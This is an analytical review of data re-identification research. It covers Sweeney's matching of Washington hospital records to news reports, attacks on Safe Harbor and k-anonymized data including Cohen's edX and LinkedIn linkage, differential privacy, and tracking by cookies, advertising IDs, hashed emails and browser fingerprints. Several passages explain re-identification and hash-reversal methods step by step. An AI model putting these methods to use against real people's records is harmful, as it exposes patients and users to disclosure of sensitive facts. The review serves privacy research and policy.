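Washington State sold a file of nearly all its hospital stays in 2011 for $50. The file covered 648,384 stays and contained no names or street addresses. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney (2015) matched it with local newspaper stories about people in hospital, most of whom had been in road accidents. Nine of these people had gone to hospitals in other states, leaving 81 to look for in the file.

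One story described a 60-year-old motorcyclist who crashed on 18 October and went to a particular hospital. Sweeney looked up his name in a public-records service to get his birth date and ZIP code. The birth date was useful because the state's file gave patients' ages in months. The file gave only the month of discharge and the length of stay, but these were enough to estimate when a patient had arrived. For example, a patient who left in October after six days must have arrived between 25 September and 25 October. Sweeney searched for a man of that age from that ZIP code, in that hospital, with a diagnosis code for a motor vehicle accident, and found one record.

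The same procedure matched 35 of the 81 people (43%) to exactly one record. Ten people matched two records, 11 matched three or more, and 25 matched none. A news reporter telephoned 14 of the 35 and reached eight, all of whom confirmed that the record was theirs. According to the article's summary, an independent third party verified all the matches, but the reported results show this only for these eight. Even if a fifth of the 35 matches had been wrong, there would have been roughly a one in eight chance that all eight people reached had been matched correctly. Ten of the 35 records mentioned drug dependency, venereal disease or other sensitive matters, and the newspapers had described most of those ten people only as accident victims.

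Washington State responded by restricting the full file to applicants who pass a review. It still sells a reduced version for 50 dollars to anyone who signs an agreement on its use.

Australia's Department of Health published a much larger file online in August 2016. It contained three decades of claims for medical services and subsidised medicines by about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population. The department had encrypted the patients' and doctors' ID numbers. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne soon worked out how to recover the doctors' numbers, and the department withdrew the file.

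In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), the three researchers showed that patients could be identified too, without decrypting any patient's number. They took facts such as year of birth and dates of operations or childbirth from public sources and looked for matching records. They found a unique match for each of seven well-known Australians, including three current or former members of parliament and a footballer, and published no names. The file covered only one in ten Australians, so any of these matches could belong to someone else with a similar history, although the length of the records makes that less likely.

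### Tests on better-protected health records

All these files contained full dates, five-digit postcodes, long histories or free text. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argued in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* that the AOL and Netflix data, the Weld file and the genome profiles were "barely or very poorly de-identified" and therefore prove little about data that experts have properly de-identified.

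The US government sponsored a test of records de-identified by the federal "Safe Harbor" method, which removes a fixed list of details but leaves, among other things, the year of birth and usually the first three digits of the ZIP code. Specialists de-identified about 15,000 records of Hispanic patients admitted to one hospital system between 2004 and 2009. A team then tried to find the patients in an expensive commercial database, and the hospital system checked the names. Barth-Jones reports that two were right, or 0.013% of the records. Even with the most cautious assumptions about what an attacker might know, the team put the risk of re-identification below 0.22%.

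Sweeney objects that the team merely repeated her search for Weld on data stripped of the details that had made it work. *Safe Harbor* had been designed with that attack in mind, so the test could show only that this attack no longer worked, not that others would fail. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* supports the objection. The researchers took data from an environmental health study, de-identified by the same method, and used participants' housing and demographics to correctly name eight of 32 people (25%) in one community. The group is small, and few medical files describe patients' houses, so the 25% rate can't be used as an estimate for hospital records. But the result shows that two files can both meet the standard and differ greatly in risk.

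*Risks to Patient Privacy*, by Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, provides the best measure of what the Safe Harbor standard achieves. They repeated the newspaper attack on hospital data from Maine and Vermont, first on the data as the states released it and then, with the same newspapers and method, on the data reduced to the Safe Harbor level.

| State | Names with one matching record, data as released | After reduction to Safe Harbor |
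|---|---|---|
| Maine | 28.3% | 3.2% |
| Vermont | 34.0% | 10.6% |

The protection removed about nine tenths of the matches in Maine and two thirds in Vermont. The remaining match rates were still hundreds of times higher than 0.013%, because these attackers knew from the news that their targets had been in hospital and why.

Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, calculated the risk for every American state by applying Golle's method to census tables, without carrying out an attack. They compared two levels of protection. Under Safe Harbor, they assumed that a file would show year of birth, sex, race and state. Under the looser "Limited Dataset" rules, which require the recipient to sign an agreement, it would also show the full birth date and county. If an attacker had a complete list of the population, between 0.01% and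 0.25% of a state's residents would be unique under Safe Harbor, and between 10% and 60% under the looser rules.

They then asked election offices what their voter lists contained and cost. In Ohio, 18.7% of residents were unique under the looser rules for an attacker with a complete list. The figure was 0.002% for an attacker with only the state's voter list, because that list gave the county and year of birth but not the full birth date. Virginia's list was free and could produce an expected 3.2 million correct matches with Limited Dataset files. West Virginia's list cost 17,000 dollars and would produce about one correct match with Safe Harbor files.

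These are low estimates for one kind of attack, in which a stranger uses voter lists from 2008 to name as many people as possible. Commercial databases contain more information than voter lists, and a neighbour can identify someone without a list. The comparison between states remains useful even as the lists change, because it shows that an election office can alter the re-identification risk of a hospital's file when the hospital has changed nothing.

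Adding a code to records can also undo their protection. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (2025) tested six kinds of code that hospitals and researchers can compute from a patient's personal details to match records without exchanging names. The test covered 25 million people from the voter lists of Florida, North Carolina and Ohio, and gave the attacker each person's code, sex, year of birth and three-digit ZIP code. The attacker re-identified between 0.6% and 2% of people with each of four kinds of code, no one with another, and 45% with the remaining one.

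### One set of attacks, two averages

El Emam and colleagues collected the attacks published up to October 2010. They kept 14 of about 1,500 articles, each describing an attack that had re-identified people, and left out genetic data and studies that only estimated a risk. Attackers re-identified an average of 26% of the people in the 11 studies that reported a total, and 34% in the health studies. Both averages were very uncertain, with ranges of 5% to 48% for all studies and 0% to 74% for the health studies.

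Five studies lie behind the 34%.

| Health data attacked | People found | Records in the file | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld's insurance file | 1 | 135,000 | 0.0007% |
| An American file, 2006 | about 435 | 550 | 79% |
| Illinois cancer registry | 18 | 20 | 90% |
| A Canadian file, 2009 | 1 | 3,510 | 0.03% |
| Government-sponsored test | 2 | 15,000 | 0.013% |

The plain average of the five percentages is 34%. Dividing the total number of people re-identified by the total number of records gives about 0.3%. El Emam and colleagues had a good reason not to pool the studies this way, because the results differed far too much to be measurements of one underlying rate. But their method gave 20 cancer patients in Illinois almost the same weight as 135,000 people in Massachusetts, and the 34% does not describe any real file.

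Both averages are also misleading about the Weld case, because Sweeney was looking for one person and found him. The same problem applies to most of the famous attacks.

| Attack | Matched or named | Share of the people sought | Share of the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld | 1 | 100% of 1 | 0.0007% of 135,000 |
| Netflix and IMDb | 2 | about 4% of a few dozen | 0.0004% of 480,189 |
| Washington State | 35 | 43% of 81 | 0.005% of 648,384 |
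| Personal Genome Project | 241 | 42% of 579 | 21% of 1,130 |
| Government-sponsored test | 2 | 0.013% of 15,000 | 0.013% of 15,000 |

For a patient whose employer might look for their record, the relevant figure is the share of people sought who were identified. The share of the whole file that was identified is a fair measure only if the attackers tried to find everybody in it, as they did in the government-sponsored test. It is almost meaningless for the Netflix data, where two researchers stopped after a few dozen attempts because of a website's terms of use.

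More usefully, the review found that only two of the 14 attacks were on data protected to an existing standard. One was the government-sponsored test. In the other, British researchers matched a sample of census records with a household survey. They found 219 unique matches and 112 with two candidates, but the table of results lists only eight as confirmed. The false matches that Barth-Jones warned about seem to have been common here, as one would expect when both files are samples and contain few precise details.

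El Emam and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to judge de-identification either way, because two studies are too few and failed attacks are less likely to be published. They calculate that 23 unpublished attacks with a success rate of 10% would be enough to make the true average significantly lower than 26%. Successful attackers may also keep quiet. The review includes an anecdote about a banker who used a cancer registry to find out which of his borrowers were ill.

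Sweeney objects that the review dismissed 11 of the 14 attacks as demonstrations by researchers. The researchers who wrote the review also had an interest in the result. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company, and that all four researchers consulted on de-identification. But the review's conclusion is more cautious than those of many of the articles that cite it.

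### Ohm, Yakowitz and their critics

Lawyers drew opposite conclusions from these few cases. In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), Ohm argued that data cannot be both useful and perfectly anonymous, because so much other information is available to match it with. He wanted lawmakers to stop treating the removal of identifiers as a solution. Jane Yakowitz replied in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011) that others had exaggerated the danger and that restricting data would deprive society of valuable research. Sweeney summarises Yakowitz's position as a claim that no real re-identifications had taken place.

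Taken literally, that claim was wrong even in 2011, because the woman in the AOL file had confirmed who she was. A narrower version is harder to refute. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in the 2011 review to demonstrate or measure a risk, two more served as evidence in court cases, and journalists carried out the last. Sweeney found no reported privacy violation from any state hospital database. But the absence of known victims is weak evidence of safety because, as Sweeney adds, it is unclear to whom anyone would report a violation, and patients who lost a job or a loan because of such a file would be unlikely to learn why.

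Ohm's position has the opposite weakness. He relied on Weld, AOL and Netflix, and none of those files had the protection that the federal standard requires. Deven McGraw, an official of the US health department, said in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that the standard was never meant to bring the risk to zero. If "anonymous" means that nobody could ever be identified, Ohm is right about nearly every useful file, but that doesn't help much in estimating whether a given file exposes one patient in four or one in ten thousand.

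Sweeney rejects both positions because neither leaves a reason to look for better technical protection. Ohm's implies that the search is futile, and Yakowitz's that it is unnecessary. She wants researchers to keep publishing attacks so that the people who release data can correct their methods, as happened with encryption.

*No Silver Bullet* (2014), by Arvind Narayanan, who had carried out the Netflix attack, and Edward Felten, responded to a paper in which Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro defended de-identification. Cavoukian and Castro had pointed out that the Netflix researchers identified only two of 480,189 subscribers. Narayanan and Felten replied that nobody can calculate a probability from a proof of concept. The attack was meant to show that a method worked, and the researchers had not tried to run it on every subscriber. Narayanan and Felten also argued that low estimates of risk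 depend on artificial limits on what the attacker knows. They saw no evidence that de-identification works, either in theory or in practice.

They were right about the Netflix denominator, and the 25% in the housing study supports their point about artificial limits. But their general conclusion goes too far, because in Maine the same attackers, using the same newspapers, found about 90% fewer matches once the data met the federal standard. De-identification therefore works to a degree, though some patients were still matched.

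In *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few described attempts to re-identify patient data that they had to include attacks on other kinds of data. They propose a risk score for a medical file that combines its contents, the outside information available, the attacker's motives, skills and resources, and the safeguards around the file. They set the weights by their own judgement, so the score can help to compare two files but does not give a probability of re-identification.

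Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, reviewed the risk from doctors' notes and letters. These can contain details that no table would include, such as that a patient lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Ford and colleagues still judge the risk very low if someone removes the identifiers and the text stays in a secure system. Their judgement depends largely on who has access to the text. An approved researcher in such a system has no easy way to compare a letter with newspapers or social media, and could lose their career by trying. If the text were on a public website, anyone who knew about the broken lift could search for it.

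## What altering the data can and cannot guarantee

A hospital that publishes its data openly online cannot control who sees it, so it can protect patients only by altering the data first. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have proposed conditions that altered data should meet to guarantee a level of protection, without the publisher having to test every file against attacks. The best known are k-anonymity, which requires people's rows to look alike, and differential privacy, which requires adding random noise to whatever the publisher releases.

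### k-anonymity on a small table

A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs in at least k rows. Sweeney's *k-anonymity* (2002) required each person's information to be indistinguishable from that of at least k − 1 other people in the same release. This is stricter than the k-map measure, which also counts people outside the table.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish nine rows with k = 3.

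| Patient | Age | Postcode | Diagnosis | Published age | Published postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 4021 | asthma | 30–39 | 402* |
| 2 | 34 | 4023 | diabetes | 30–39 | 402* |
| 3 | 38 | 4021 | migraine | 30–39 | 402* |
| 4 | 52 | 4021 | lung cancer | 50–59 | 402* |
| 5 | 55 | 4023 | lung cancer | 50–59 | 402* |
| 6 | 57 | 4023 | lung cancer | 50–59 | 402* |
| 7 | 61 | 4035 | depression | 60–69 | 403* |
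| 8 | 64 | 4036 | bipolar disorder | 60–69 | 403* |
| 9 | 68 | 4035 | schizophrenia | 60–69 | 403* |

Shortening the postcodes and giving only the decade of age puts the rows into three groups of three. Someone who knows patient 2's exact age and postcode then finds three rows that fit, and has one chance in three of picking the right one. Both changes are needed. If only the postcodes were shortened, each patient could still be singled out by age, because no two are the same age. If only the ages were changed, patient 2 would still be the only person in their thirties in postcode 4023.

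The table can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. All three patients in their fifties have lung cancer, so a neighbour who knows that patient 5 is in the table learns her diagnosis. *A-COMPASS* (2026) gives a similar example in which both 36-year-olds in one postcode area used 4,800 kilowatt-hours of energy. Even when the diagnoses in a group differ, someone with extra knowledge can sometimes work out which one a patient has. A colleague who knows that patient 3 has neither asthma nor diabetes can conclude that she has migraine.

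### l-diversity and t-closeness

*l-diversity* requires every group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the confidential attribute, which in the simplest reading means l different values. The hospital could merge the patients in their thirties and fifties into one group aged 30 to 59. That group would have four different diagnoses and the other group three, so the table would be 3-diverse.

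Half of the merged group would still have lung cancer. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, describe a worse case, in which 1% of the people in a dataset have a disease but half of one group do. The group is as diverse as a yes-or-no attribute allows, yet anyone who learns that a person is in it can raise their estimate of the chance that the person has the disease from 1% to 50%. Different values can also be too similar to hide much, as with the patients in their sixties, whose three different diagnoses are all psychiatric.

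*t-closeness* limits how far the distribution of diagnoses in any group may differ from the distribution in the whole table. A common measure of this difference is the earth mover's distance, the amount of one distribution that must be moved to match the other. If all diagnoses count as equally far apart, the distance is one third for the merged group and two thirds for the patients in their sixties. For any limit t below 0.4, the hospital would have to put all nine patients in one group. A researcher could then no longer see that the lung cancer patients were all in their fifties.

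A table of nine rows exaggerates this loss of information, but privacy still conflicts with research, because a researcher who studies age and illness wants to know exactly how the groups differ. Even t = 0 would not hide a person's disease if everyone in the table had the same one.

These conditions can also fail when publishers release data about the same people more than once. Suppose patient 2 also attended another hospital, whose 3-anonymous table puts him in a group with the diagnoses diabetes, eczema and gout. Anyone who knows that he attended both hospitals can see that diabetes is the only diagnosis the two groups share.

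Long records are even harder to protect. *Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2005 analysis in which even k = 2 severely damaged the usefulness of data with 10 to 15 quasi-identifiers. In a shopping history, every purchase is a possible quasi-identifier, because nobody can predict which purchases an attacker will know about.

### What careful coarsening gives away

Defenders of k-anonymity could answer many of these attacks by treating every column as a quasi-identifier, including the diagnosis. l-diversity and t-closeness would then add nothing to k-anonymity, because no confidential column would be left to protect. *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (Cohen, 2022) showed that such a table can still leak information if the publisher coarsens each value along a fixed scale, such as city, country and continent, and coarsens no row more than necessary.

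A simplified version of one of Cohen's examples has four people, two yes-or-no attributes and k = 2.

| Person | Old | Rich | Published "old" | Published "rich" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | hidden |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | hidden |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |

If persons 1 and 3 had both been rich, or both not rich, their rows would already have matched and the publisher would have had no reason to hide anything. A reader who sees only the published columns therefore knows that exactly one of the two people is rich. Cohen calls recovering such hidden detail *downcoding*.

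A larger example uses k = 10 and clustered data. In a cluster of ten people, nine are close to the cluster's average on every attribute, and the tenth varies more. For each attribute, the publisher can show either a narrow band around the average or a wide one, and needs the wide band only if the tenth person falls outside the narrow one. For each attribute, the reader can therefore put the nine people back in the narrow band and tell whether the tenth belongs there too.

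Cohen proved that for some data of this kind, every method that meets the two conditions leaks detail about a fixed share of the records, however large the dataset. With more contrived data, an attacker can recover every value in every record with a probability as close to one as desired.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez object that publishers very rarely coarsen as little as possible, because the best solution is hard to compute. The best solution for a whole table is indeed hard to compute, but Cohen's condition is weaker and a computer can meet it efficiently. Still, Cohen knew of no free software that guarantees even this condition. Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data*, add that the attacker has to know how the data are distributed, and that an attack on specially constructed data may not work on real data.

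Cohen replies that even a contrived counterexample proves that k-anonymity depends on an unstated assumption about the data. This is a good answer to the claim that k-anonymity always protects people, but it doesn't show how many real tables leak.

Chhillar and colleagues came closer to real practice by attacking the output of ARX, a free program widely used for health data. In the mode they studied, ARX forms groups one after another and gives priority to the finest level of detail at which k rows still match. When it produces a coarse group, an attacker can infer that certain finer groups were not available and rule out many of the original values without any outside data.

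They tested the attack on records from community clinics and on a public hospital dataset. With four attributes from the hospital data, the attack reduced the number of possible original values for a group by an average factor of 37 at k = 3 and about 10,000 at k = 7. Raising k made the attack more effective because ARX had to form coarser groups, which revealed more about its earlier choices.

These factors are less alarming than they sound, because at k = 3 the average group still had about six trillion possibilities left, and the four attributes described hospitals' identities, costs and wages, not patients. The attack disproves the claim that a k-anonymous table is safe from anyone without outside information, but it named nobody. ARX's developers added a warning to their documentation in August 2025.

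### Online students and their LinkedIn profiles

Cohen also attacked a real dataset, this time by linkage. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, edX, k-anonymized with k = 5. Experts had prepared the file under American education-privacy law, working with the universities' lawyers.

They had protected 17 sets of quasi-identifiers separately. One set listed the courses in which a student had enrolled, and each of the others combined gender, year of birth and country with enrolment and the number of forum posts in a single course. They had not protected the combination of all 17 sets, on which 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique. Many students had left out their gender or year of birth, so some of these matches would be uncertain. When Cohen counted a missing value as a possible match for any value, 9,125 students were still unique.

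The enrolment set was not 5-anonymous even by itself. The experts had first made it 5-anonymous, but they later deleted rows to protect the other sets, which left 245 students each with a unique list of courses.

An employer would know less than this, but people often list course certificates on their CVs. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting tools and looked for 135 students with distinctive certificates. Three had a matching profile, and the edX file showed that each had also failed to complete a course.

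Nobody confirmed the three matches, because an ethics board had forbidden contact with the students. Cohen roughly estimates that they are 90 to 95% likely to be correct. Three out of 135 is a low yield, particularly as Cohen had picked students who were easy to recognise. The kind of data involved matters more than the yield, since El Emam and colleagues had found only two attacks on data that met an existing standard. The three matches came from combining facts that the publishers had protected separately, although Gadotti and colleagues describe Cohen's attack on real data as one that exploits minimal coarsening.

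### A mathematical definition of singling out

Matching a LinkedIn profile gives the attacker a name, but European law also mentions singling out, which doesn't require one. Cohen and Nissim (2019; final version 2020) turned singling out into a mathematical test in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*. In their test, an attacker sees whatever the publisher releases and writes a description, which *isolates* someone if it fits exactly one row of the original data.

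An attacker who has seen nothing can often do this. Among 365 randomly chosen people, "born on 15 March" has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one. In general, if a description fits a share w of the population, the chance that it fits exactly one of n people is

n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1).

Someone who guesses blindly, without seeing the published data, may still choose a description that fits exactly one person in a dataset of n people. The chance is highest when the description fits one in n people in the population, and is then about 37% for any large n. A publisher can't be blamed for a success that needed no data, so Cohen and Nissim compare the attacker with someone who guesses blindly using an equally rare description. In a dataset of 365 people, a blind guess succeeds about 1% of the time if the description fits one person in 36,500, and about once in 2.7 million attempts if it fits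 one in a billion.

They give the example of a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on 15 March. An attacker who isolated people with descriptions this rare 10% of the time would fall below 37%, but could hardly be guessing. If 37% were the limit for every description, a publisher who released somebody's complete row one time in five would pass the test. A very rare description is also likely to fit only one person in the population, which makes it more useful for finding that person elsewhere.

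k-anonymity fails this test. Suppose a published group contains five people who share a long list of coarsened attributes, so that almost nobody else fits the list. The attacker adds a condition that is true of about one person in five, such as being born in the first six days of a month, if the original data contain the full birth date. The chance that exactly one of the five meets it is (4/5)^4, or 41%. As the whole description is at least as rare as the list, blind guessing would almost never have succeeded. For larger groups, the chance falls towards 37%.

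This attack needs much less than downcoding does. It works even if the attacker doesn't know how the data are distributed and the publisher coarsens them more than necessary. But the original data must vary enough for the extra condition to split the group, and the published list must be rare. The nine-patient table would be a poor target, because thousands of people may be in their fifties and live in an area whose code begins with 402. Because publishers try to keep as much detail as they can, Cohen and Nissim expect most k-anonymous tables to contain rare lists, but they did not measure how many do.

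The attacker also can't tell which of the descriptions worked. Cohen's 2022 paper presents an attack without this weakness, for data coarsened no more than necessary. It proves that an attacker can isolate many people at once with near certainty, again for specially chosen data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a condition on the method of release, not on the published table. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a method that adds some randomness to its output. M is *ε-differentially private* if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

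Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The parameter ε (epsilon) therefore limits how much anyone can learn from the output about one person's record. At ε = 0, the output reveals nothing about the data and is useless. A common variant adds a small number δ (delta) to the bound on each result's probability, which allows rare exceptions.

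Suppose the method is used to answer a yes-or-no question about one patient, such as whether she has diabetes, and is equally accurate whichever answer is true. The inequality then implies that the method is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible accuracy about one patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
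| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Statistics about many people lose far less accuracy than individual records do. Suppose a hospital counts 3,000 patients with diabetes. One patient can change that count by at most one. The usual method adds random noise whose average size is this largest possible change divided by ε. The average error is therefore one patient at ε = 1 and ten patients at ε = 0.1, which hardly matters in a count of 3,000. But one patient's age could be anything from 0 to 100, so the same method would add an average error of 100 years at ε = 1.

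Differential privacy limits how much a record can differ from one patient to another, but a record is useful to a patient's doctor only because it would be different for a different patient. No better method of adding noise can remove this conflict. The same applies to notes that a service keeps to help a particular user.

Differential privacy passes Cohen and Nissim's test. They proved that the attacker's chance of isolating someone is at most n × (e^ε × w + δ). Among 365 people (n), with a description that fits one person in a billion (w), ε = 1 and δ = 0, this bound is about one in a million. With ε = 20, the bound is above one, so it rules out nothing.

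Differential privacy makes repeated releases easier to account for than k-anonymity does, because the values of ε add up. A hospital that published statistics about the same patients every week with ε = 0.5 would reach a total of 26 within a year. According to Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, many real applications that began with ε at 1 or below accumulated two- or three-digit values. They argue that a publisher with a large ε still has to test the data against attacks, because the inequality then guarantees little. This is a fair criticism of how organisations use differential privacy, though the noise may protect people better than the inequality guarantees.

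Even a small ε does not prevent every unwelcome inference. If a hospital's statistics show that most patients in their fifties from one area have lung cancer, a neighbour can draw conclusions about someone of that age, whether or not the statistics included that person's record.

### How much the formal results settle

A method can also pass Cohen and Nissim's test and still be unsafe. A single exact count passes, but a set of exact counts about the same people can be enough to single someone out, even if the number of counts grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rows. The test also assumes that the rows are independent random draws and that the attacker knows nothing else about the people in the dataset. Cohen and Nissim therefore treat passing as necessary for anonymity but not sufficient. Failing is more informative, because a method meant to anonymise any data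 should work in this simple case.

In 2014, European regulators concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy might not. Cohen and Nissim found no mathematical analysis behind this view, and their theorems support the opposite conclusion. One can reply that the legal test is what somebody is reasonably likely to do, whereas their theorem on k-anonymity concerns what an attacker could do with some datasets. That reply can support a claim that a particular k-anonymous table prevents singling out, but not a general rule that k-anonymity does.

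Gadotti and colleagues describe a wider dispute between "formalists", who want guarantees that hold in almost any context, and "pragmatists", who also rely on contracts, access controls and other security measures. Gadotti and colleagues recommend combining formal methods with attacks on the actual data. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez would rather keep k-anonymity but change its definition to require that no attacker who knows the method and has outside data can link a record correctly with probability above 1/k. The new definition excludes Cohen's attacks, but the publisher still has to prove that a given method meets it.

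*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) examines search histories, the kind of data AOL released in 2006, prepared for sharing under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The European Commission considers the risk of re-identification too high if an attacker could probably find some searches by a chosen person, could probably name the person behind a randomly chosen search, or could identify many people by fairly simple means. To make people's searches anonymous, the Commission requires alteration to reduce the risk only to a "residual" level and relies on contracts with the recipients to make it "insignificant".

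## Codes that follow people: cookies, device numbers, fingerprints and hashed emails

Hospitals and search companies alter data before releasing it so that outsiders can't recognise the people described. But advertising companies want to recognise people, because they choose adverts based on what each person has done before. So they use codes that stay with a browser, phone or customer for as long as possible.

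| Code | Origin | Who can use it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie identifier | A website or tracking company stores a random string in the browser | The company that set it, on every site that carries its content | Until it expires or the user deletes it |
| Mobile advertising identifier | Apple or Google assigns it to the phone | Apps on the phone and the companies they send it to | Until the user resets it or switches it off |
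| Browser fingerprint | A script combines properties of the browser and device | Any site that runs such a script | Until one of the properties changes |
| Hashed email address or phone number | A company puts the address or number through a public formula | Any recipient that has the same address or number on file | As long as the person keeps the address or number |

A *cookie* is a small piece of text that a website stores in the browser, which sends it back on later visits. A tracking company whose adverts or scripts appear on many websites can read its own cookie on all of them and join one person's visits into a single record. *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) cites a measurement that found cookies from such companies on 60% of websites. It also reports that users or browsers reset about 10% of cookies within a day and just over 30% within a month, so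 most last longer than a month.

A *mobile advertising identifier* links a person's activity across apps. Many apps sell their advertising space by automatic auction and broadcast data about the user to invite bids. According to Krebs on Security (2024), dozens and sometimes hundreds of advertising networks may receive a user's location and other identifying information. Losing bidders receive the data too. App developers may not know how widely the data are shared. EFF (2026) found that some of the software kits that advertising companies supply to developers automatically send users' locations to systems that data brokers use.

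A *browser fingerprint* is a code that a site computes from details of the browser and device, without storing anything on the device. Every request to a website includes a few of these details, such as the browser version. A script on the page can also collect the screen size, time zone, language and fonts, and can make the browser draw a hidden image whose pixels differ slightly from one graphics chip to another. The site can compute the same code on the next visit even if the user has deleted their cookies.

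### Why hashing does not anonymise

A *hash function* is a public formula that turns any text into a string of fixed length. In an example from staff of the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, the phone number 123-456-7890 becomes 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130. Companies have often called hashed data anonymous because the string looks meaningless and there is no practical way to calculate the number directly from it.

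But hashing the same email address with the same formula always gives the same string, so two companies can match their lists. Suppose a shop hashes Anna Berg's email address and sends the result to a social network. The network hashes all its users' addresses with the same formula, finds the same string next to Anna Berg's account and learns that she is a customer of the shop. The FTC alleged that the online counselling service BetterHelp sent hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would match them, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target adverts.

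Someone without a matching list can try every possible input. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can hash them all in ten seconds. *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018) notes that Australians have fewer than 400,000 surnames, so hashing every one takes seconds. The paper puts the modern security requirement at 2^128 or more possible inputs, whereas ten billion is only about 2^33. Nobody has a complete list of email addresses, but an attacker can hash any list of known ones.

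A company can prevent outsiders from guessing the inputs by mixing a secret key into each one before hashing it. Anyone with the key can still try every possible input. The hash also remains a stable indirect identifier, since the same person gets the same string every time.

### Thirty days under one code

Suppose a weather app records a phone's location once a day for thirty days, at random times, and gives each record a new code. A buyer of the data sees thirty codes with one location each, mixed in with the records of the app's other users. One record shows a phone in an apartment building at 11 pm, but its owner could be a resident or a dinner guest. Another shows a phone at a fertility clinic, and nothing in the data links it to the first record.

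Now suppose the app uses one code for all thirty days. Thirteen of the locations are in the same apartment building at night or in the early morning, and eleven are at the same school during working hours. The owner almost certainly lives in the building and works at the school. If the building has 40 working residents, and one in 200 of the town's workers has a job at the school, the chance that none of the other 39 works there is (199/200)^39, or 82%. The real chance is somewhat lower, because people tend to live near their work. A staff list and the names on the doorbells may then be enough to identify the owner, whose visit to the clinic is in the same record.

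The two cases have the same locations and differ only in the code. The finding that four places and times single out 95% of phone users also depends on a code that joins each person's records. Changing the code every day would protect the owner much less if the app recorded locations around the clock, because a 24-hour track like the one in the EDPB's example is enough to reveal the owner's home. Anyone could then use the address to rejoin the thirty tracks.

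### How distinctive browsers are

For more than 15 years, researchers have measured how many browsers have a fingerprint that is unique within the sample. *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reviews the large studies. Peter Eckersley ran the first in 2010, on a website where people could test their own browsers, and Pierre Laperdrix and colleagues ran a similar test site a few years later. *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) and *Guess Who?* (Andriamilanto, Allard and Le Guelvouit, 2020) instead used fingerprints from visitors to one of the 15 most popular French websites. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) used fingerprints collected from Americans who answered a survey.

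| Study | Sample | Attributes | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley, 2010 | 470,161 fingerprints, test site | 8 | 83.6% |
| Laperdrix and colleagues, 2016 | 118,934 fingerprints, test site | 17 | 89.4% |
| Gómez-Boix and colleagues | 2,067,942 fingerprints, French website | 17 | 33.6% |
| Andriamilanto and colleagues | 4,145,408 fingerprints, same website | 216 | 81% |
| Berke and colleagues | 8,400 people, survey | 13 | 60.2% |

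With 17 attributes measured in each case, 89.4% of fingerprints were unique on the second test site and 33.6% on the French website. People who visit a site to test their browser's privacy probably have more unusual browsers than the average reader of a popular website. The French sample was also much larger, and Berke and colleagues found that the unique share falls as a sample grows. Browsers had also dropped plugins that used to reveal a lot about a device.

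The two French studies cover the same website and, according to *A Large-scale Empirical Analysis of Browser Fingerprints Properties for Web Authentication* (2020), the same six months. The rise from 33.6% to 81% therefore comes mainly from reading 216 attributes instead of 17. The 33.6% figure is good evidence that a few common attributes don't single out most people in a large group, but it doesn't apply to a tracker that reads as many attributes as it can.

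The number of bits measured in a sample doesn't establish how distinctive browser fingerprints are worldwide. Eckersley estimated that a browser carried at least 18.1 bits of information, but a sample of 470,161 fingerprints can show at most 18.8 bits, even if all of them are different. The true figure could therefore have been much higher. *An Improved Entropy Measure for Web Browser Fingerprinting Risk* (Berke, Bacis and Syed, 2026) shows that the usual measures rise or fall with the size of the dataset. It recommends Tsallis entropy, one form of which is the chance that two randomly chosen browsers have different fingerprints. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it.

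Adding up the bits of separate attributes overstates how identifying they are together if the attributes are correlated. A birthday, for example, already reveals the star sign. Bacis and colleagues studied millions of Chrome browsers on the sites their users actually visited and found many such correlations, for example between keyboard layout and language.

### Following a fingerprint as it changes

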